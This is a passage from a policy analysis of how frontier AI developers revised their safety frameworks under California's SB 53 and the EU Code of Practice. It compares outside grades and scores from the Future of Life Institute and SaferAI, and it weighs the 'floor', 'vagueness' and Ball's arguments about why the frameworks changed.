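Developers were borrowing from one another before either law took effect. In February 2025, Meta limited its framework to catastrophes that are plausible, newly possible because of AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Two months later, OpenAI used very similar conditions. In 2026, Meta called its new reports "preparedness" reports, using a word OpenAI had long used for its own framework. Borrowing could also explain some of the resemblance between Google's and Meta's texts.

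Meta's products changed at the same time. According to Fortune, Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up before releasing Muse Spark. By July, Weiss reports, it claimed that an updated version outperformed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company with more capable models has more reason to write tests for hacking and loss of control, whatever the law requires. Meta gave a similar reason when it announced the framework, saying that its protections had to "keep pace" as its AI became more capable.

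In February 2025, Google's framework already had levels for models that might undermine human control, while Meta's covered only misuse by people. Some of the difference between the two companies therefore existed before either had to decide whether to sign the Code. Signing may have been easier for Google because its framework was already closer to what the Code required.

SB 53 best explains Meta's summaries on internal use, and the Code best explains Google's rule on revisiting its framework early. The largest change the two companies share concerns loss of control, and the Code, SB 53, imitation and more capable models would all have pushed them toward it.

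## Do outside assessors find the rewritten frameworks stronger?

Outside assessors have found some of the rewritten frameworks more detailed, but their scores don't show a clear improvement. They have graded few of the documents that developers wrote for the two laws. The main scores come from two nonprofits: the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk management. There appears to be no published study that scores frameworks against SB 53 or the Code itself.

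### The 2025 comparison with the Code

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared five frameworks with Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires measurable risk tiers. It described the texts without scoring them, and found that none of the five public texts had the full set of required tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had defined their thresholds mainly in words, and the institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular test results. Only xAI had set numerical limits for releasing a model, but it hadn't tied them to any threat scenario or said which safeguards a bad result would trigger.

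### The institute's grades for safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades AI companies from A+ to F in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise. For safety frameworks, they considered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each expert chose how much weight to give these subjects, and the institute averaged the grades.

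Two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allow a comparison over time. The summer edition came out in July, the same month as the Code, and the winter edition came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Text graded in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and the March 2026 compliance framework |
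| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and its successor |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | Risk Management Framework of August 2025 |

A one-step grade change, such as from C to C+, is weak evidence that a framework improved, because some grades moved when the text stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both rose from C to C+ in the second half of 2025 without revising their frameworks in that time. xAI fell from D+ to D between December and July on the same August 2025 document. The panel gained a member in 2026, and reviewers may also have judged an old text more harshly as models became more capable.

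The last column matters more than the grades because the index compares texts from before and after SB 53 took effect for only three developers. Anthropic and Meta rose by one step, and Google fell by one. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI had published its compliance framework six days earlier, but the grading sheet doesn't list it. The sheet also omits xAI's December 2025 framework, and xAI's June text appeared too late to be included.

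The institute concluded that developers had published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google doesn't say clearly who makes decisions. They also found that Meta gives its board no stated power over deployment, and that xAI names no body to make or oversee decisions.

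The panel also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose to B-, the highest of any company. Reviewers credited its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat modelling, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews. A company can therefore earn a better grade for describing its process in more detail while withdrawing its strongest promise.

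Some of the evidence on the grading sheet was also inaccurate. The institute described Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures as a positive change, but the previous policy already included one. It also wrote that Meta had disclosed no specific thresholds or benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, although Meta's new framework gives example refusal rates on the BioTIER test. These mistakes could have raised Anthropic's grade and lowered Meta's.

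### Framework grades and overall ranks

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These ranks are based on overall scores, which also cover each company's conduct, research and openness, and its models' performance in safety tests.

Meta's rise is weak evidence that its new framework is stronger. Its overall score went from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where a C is worth 2, but it would have come fourth in 2026 even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had dropped below that level. Its framework grade improved by one step, while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

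xAI's fall had even less to do with its framework. Its grade for governance and accountability went from D to F, and its grade for sharing information from C to D. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. It also received an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of minors. The overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but xAI's framework grade fell by only one step.

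### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher assigned the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency across companies. SaferAI gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". It published a quotation and reasons for each score.

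Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A framework that combined the best answer on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI attributes the low scores partly to the field being young, since the other industries developed their practices over decades. But on governance, the combined best answers would have scored 75%, while the median framework scored 20%. That gap is harder to excuse, because companies can copy risk committees and internal audits from banks without waiting for new research.

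These scores are mostly a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the compliance framework, which California could enforce, because it considered the policy "more comprehensive".

Two developers revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both lost marks for wording. SaferAI marked down xAI's August 2025 text for dropping the February draft's promise of outside testing and for replacing "would" with "may" in several places. It marked down Google DeepMind's version 3.0 for vaguer thresholds, for the clause on rivals' safeguards, and for no longer naming its review councils. Google had written in version 2.0 that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models, but changed this in version 3.0 to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

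The institute's panel, by contrast, raised Google's grade from D+ to C+ after version 3.0 appeared, the only change of more than one step in the table. Both assessments can be right, because Google added a threshold for manipulation but weakened several promises about risks it already covered. Of the four areas SaferAI recommended covering, it noted that Google was the only developer to cover them all. SaferAI listed only the changes that lowered Google's score, so its comparison doesn't show whether the revision as a whole scored lower.

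Microsoft and xAI would probably each lose marks on one of SaferAI's criteria if it scored their later revisions. SaferAI gave Microsoft 90% for describing its governance, partly because Microsoft reviewed its framework every six months, but Microsoft has since moved to yearly reviews. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for protecting employees who report problems, but xAI has since removed its promise of protection.

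### Assessments without scores

METR's comparisons record which subjects a framework covers, but not how well it covers them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR noted that xAI and Magic relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than other developers did. xAI's June 2026 framework has no such benchmarks, so that description of xAI is out of date.

METR's example framework of November 2025 is the closest thing to a checklist for both laws. An assessor could use its key to the two laws to look for topics missing from a company's framework, but a framework could cover every topic and still fall short of the Code's state-of-the-art standard.

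The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts from 30 countries helped prepare, also gives no ranking. According to Gallagher, it found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness was still uncertain and outside checks on compliance were limited.

### What scores can't measure

Assessors can score only what they can see. If a company publishes vague tiers but gives the AI Office precise ones, its score will be too low. If a score falls over time, the company may have dropped a safeguard or only stopped describing it in public.

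Longer text can also raise a framework's score without committing the company to anything. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its leaders' attitude to risk, partly because xAI said it "seriously considers safety and security". An outsider couldn't prove that xAI had breached a statement like that. SaferAI acknowledges that it checked whether frameworks contained commitments, not whether the commitments were good. A company could therefore score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass.

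Companies can also promise more easily when they are unlikely to have to act on it. G42 came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Meta and Google, and SaferAI suggests that developers with less capable models may face less pressure to put their commitments into practice. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. A high score does not show that a company keeps its commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to share test results.

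### Two explanations and how to test them

People who agree on what changed in the frameworks still disagree about why. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would set a minimum that every large developer has to meet and make later changes visible. The Midas Project argues that a law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules rewards them for writing vague ones. Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, defends letting developers decide what goes in their frameworks.

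Each argument rests on premises that predict different changes to the text.

| Argument | Premise | Change that would support it | Change that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | The law makes developers cover subjects they would otherwise omit | A developer adds a duty on a subject that was missing | A required subject stays missing, or gets a heading with no duty |
| Floor | Developers can't weaken a framework unnoticed | A changelog lists each loosening and the reason for it | A loosening goes unmentioned, or the developer calls it a clarification |
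| Floor | Developers who promise more than the minimum will go on doing so | A promise beyond the statute survives in the enforceable text | A developer cuts a promise back to the legal minimum |
| Vagueness | Developers can choose which promises are enforceable | A firm promise appears only in a voluntary document | A developer adds an optional promise to its enforceable text |
| Vagueness | Penalties make precise promises costly | Numbers and firm duties disappear once a breach is punishable | The same loosening happens before any penalty applies, or new numbers appear afterwards |
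| Vagueness | Nothing in the law pushes developers towards precision | Several developers adopt the same loose wording | A passage becomes precise after a regulator asks about it |
| Ball's defence | Developers can improve standards faster than legislators | A better test replaces an outdated one | A developer removes a test and puts nothing in its place |

### The floor

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because a developer that has to describe how it manages risks from internal use can't leave the subject out. xAI's framework didn't cover this in August 2025, and the company added a sentence on it two days before SB 53 took effect. But a very weak answer would meet SB 53's requirement on any of its ten subjects.

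SaferAI supports Anthropic's diagnosis on visibility. It found that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or just weakened a commitment. xAI and Google gave no clear justification for the weaker passages in their 2025 revisions. Anthropic did explain why it dropped its pause commitment in 2026, and SaferAI cites this as proof that companies can be more open. But SB 53 didn't require that explanation, because it accompanied a voluntary document. A better test is how developers explain changes to the texts California can enforce. Google's changelog for version 3.1, for example, is incomplete.

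The third premise is the weakest. In theory, a legal minimum helps careful companies by stopping rivals from undercutting them. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that one company can't control a risk that depends on every frontier developer. A law that binds all of them could solve that problem, but only for the measures it requires. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to pause, so it gave Anthropic no assurance that its rivals would pause too.

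### The vagueness argument

Gallagher sees three gaps in the laws: weak minimum standards, no independent check that a company followed its framework, and nothing to stop the company from weakening that framework. She concludes that rules written by the companies "will converge on the weakest rules". She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

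Part of her argument conflicts with the rest. She says a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter OpenAI, which was then valued at $730 billion. If the penalty is that trivial, fear of it can't be a strong reason to write vaguely. Her argument works better if companies fear something else, such as a long investigation or a public finding that they broke the law. SaferAI also accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but it sees this exposure as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

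The timing also weakens the argument, because both revisions in which SaferAI found weaker wording came out before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could impose fines. SaferAI also found discretionary language about pausing in most of the twelve frameworks. Companies therefore had other reasons to avoid firm commitments, though they may also have anticipated the laws.

Some evidence from after SB 53 took effect concerns whether Google had to reassess Deep Think. The version Google released on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said the earlier ones applied, and later added that it had done additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that this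 version of Deep Think had run on a new model from the start.

Two months later, Google narrowed its promise to reassess updated models. This is what we would expect if the vagueness argument is right, though there are also practical reasons for such a change. OpenAI's compliance framework omits the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

Developers also appear to have converged on similar wording. The Future of Life Institute quotes the March 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework, under which Anthropic decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI and xAI later used the same phrase. It can still be meaningful, depending on how the developer defines the tiers. Anthropic defined two tiers for each of the four risks, while xAI published none.

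The institute's reading of Anthropic's framework also complicates Gallagher's claim that it has no binding mitigations. The institute lists "required mitigations" as part of what defines the tiers for CBRN weapons. For other safeguards, it describes a process for judging whether more are needed, which leaves Anthropic more discretion. The framework applies mainly to models Anthropic has deployed outside the company. It "may" also cover some internal uses, while Anthropic is still developing separate processes for others. Gallagher's claim therefore seems too broad for the March version, but it is stronger for internal use, which SB 53 specifically requires a framework to address.

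### Ball's defence and the alternatives

According to Gallagher, Ball thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe what a framework should contain. He argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The frameworks' history partly supports him. If California had written xAI's limit on the MASK honesty test into law in 2025, it would have locked in a grading method that xAI has since changed. Anthropic also found that some of its early thresholds led to long arguments about whether a model had reached them.

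Ball's argument justifies letting developers replace their standards, but not letting them remove one without publishing another, as xAI did with its limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers. A legislature could require every framework to contain some measurable limit and leave the choice of test to the developer. The Code already takes roughly this approach with its risk tiers, although the public can't see whether signatories comply.

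Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should write them either. She points to American financial reporting as a model, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Nobody has yet created such a system for frontier AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

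Independent audits alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. The yearly audits that Illinois will require have the same limitation, but they could uncover breaches that scores based on public documents miss. A developer with a vague framework would also have to show the auditor what it had done to follow it.
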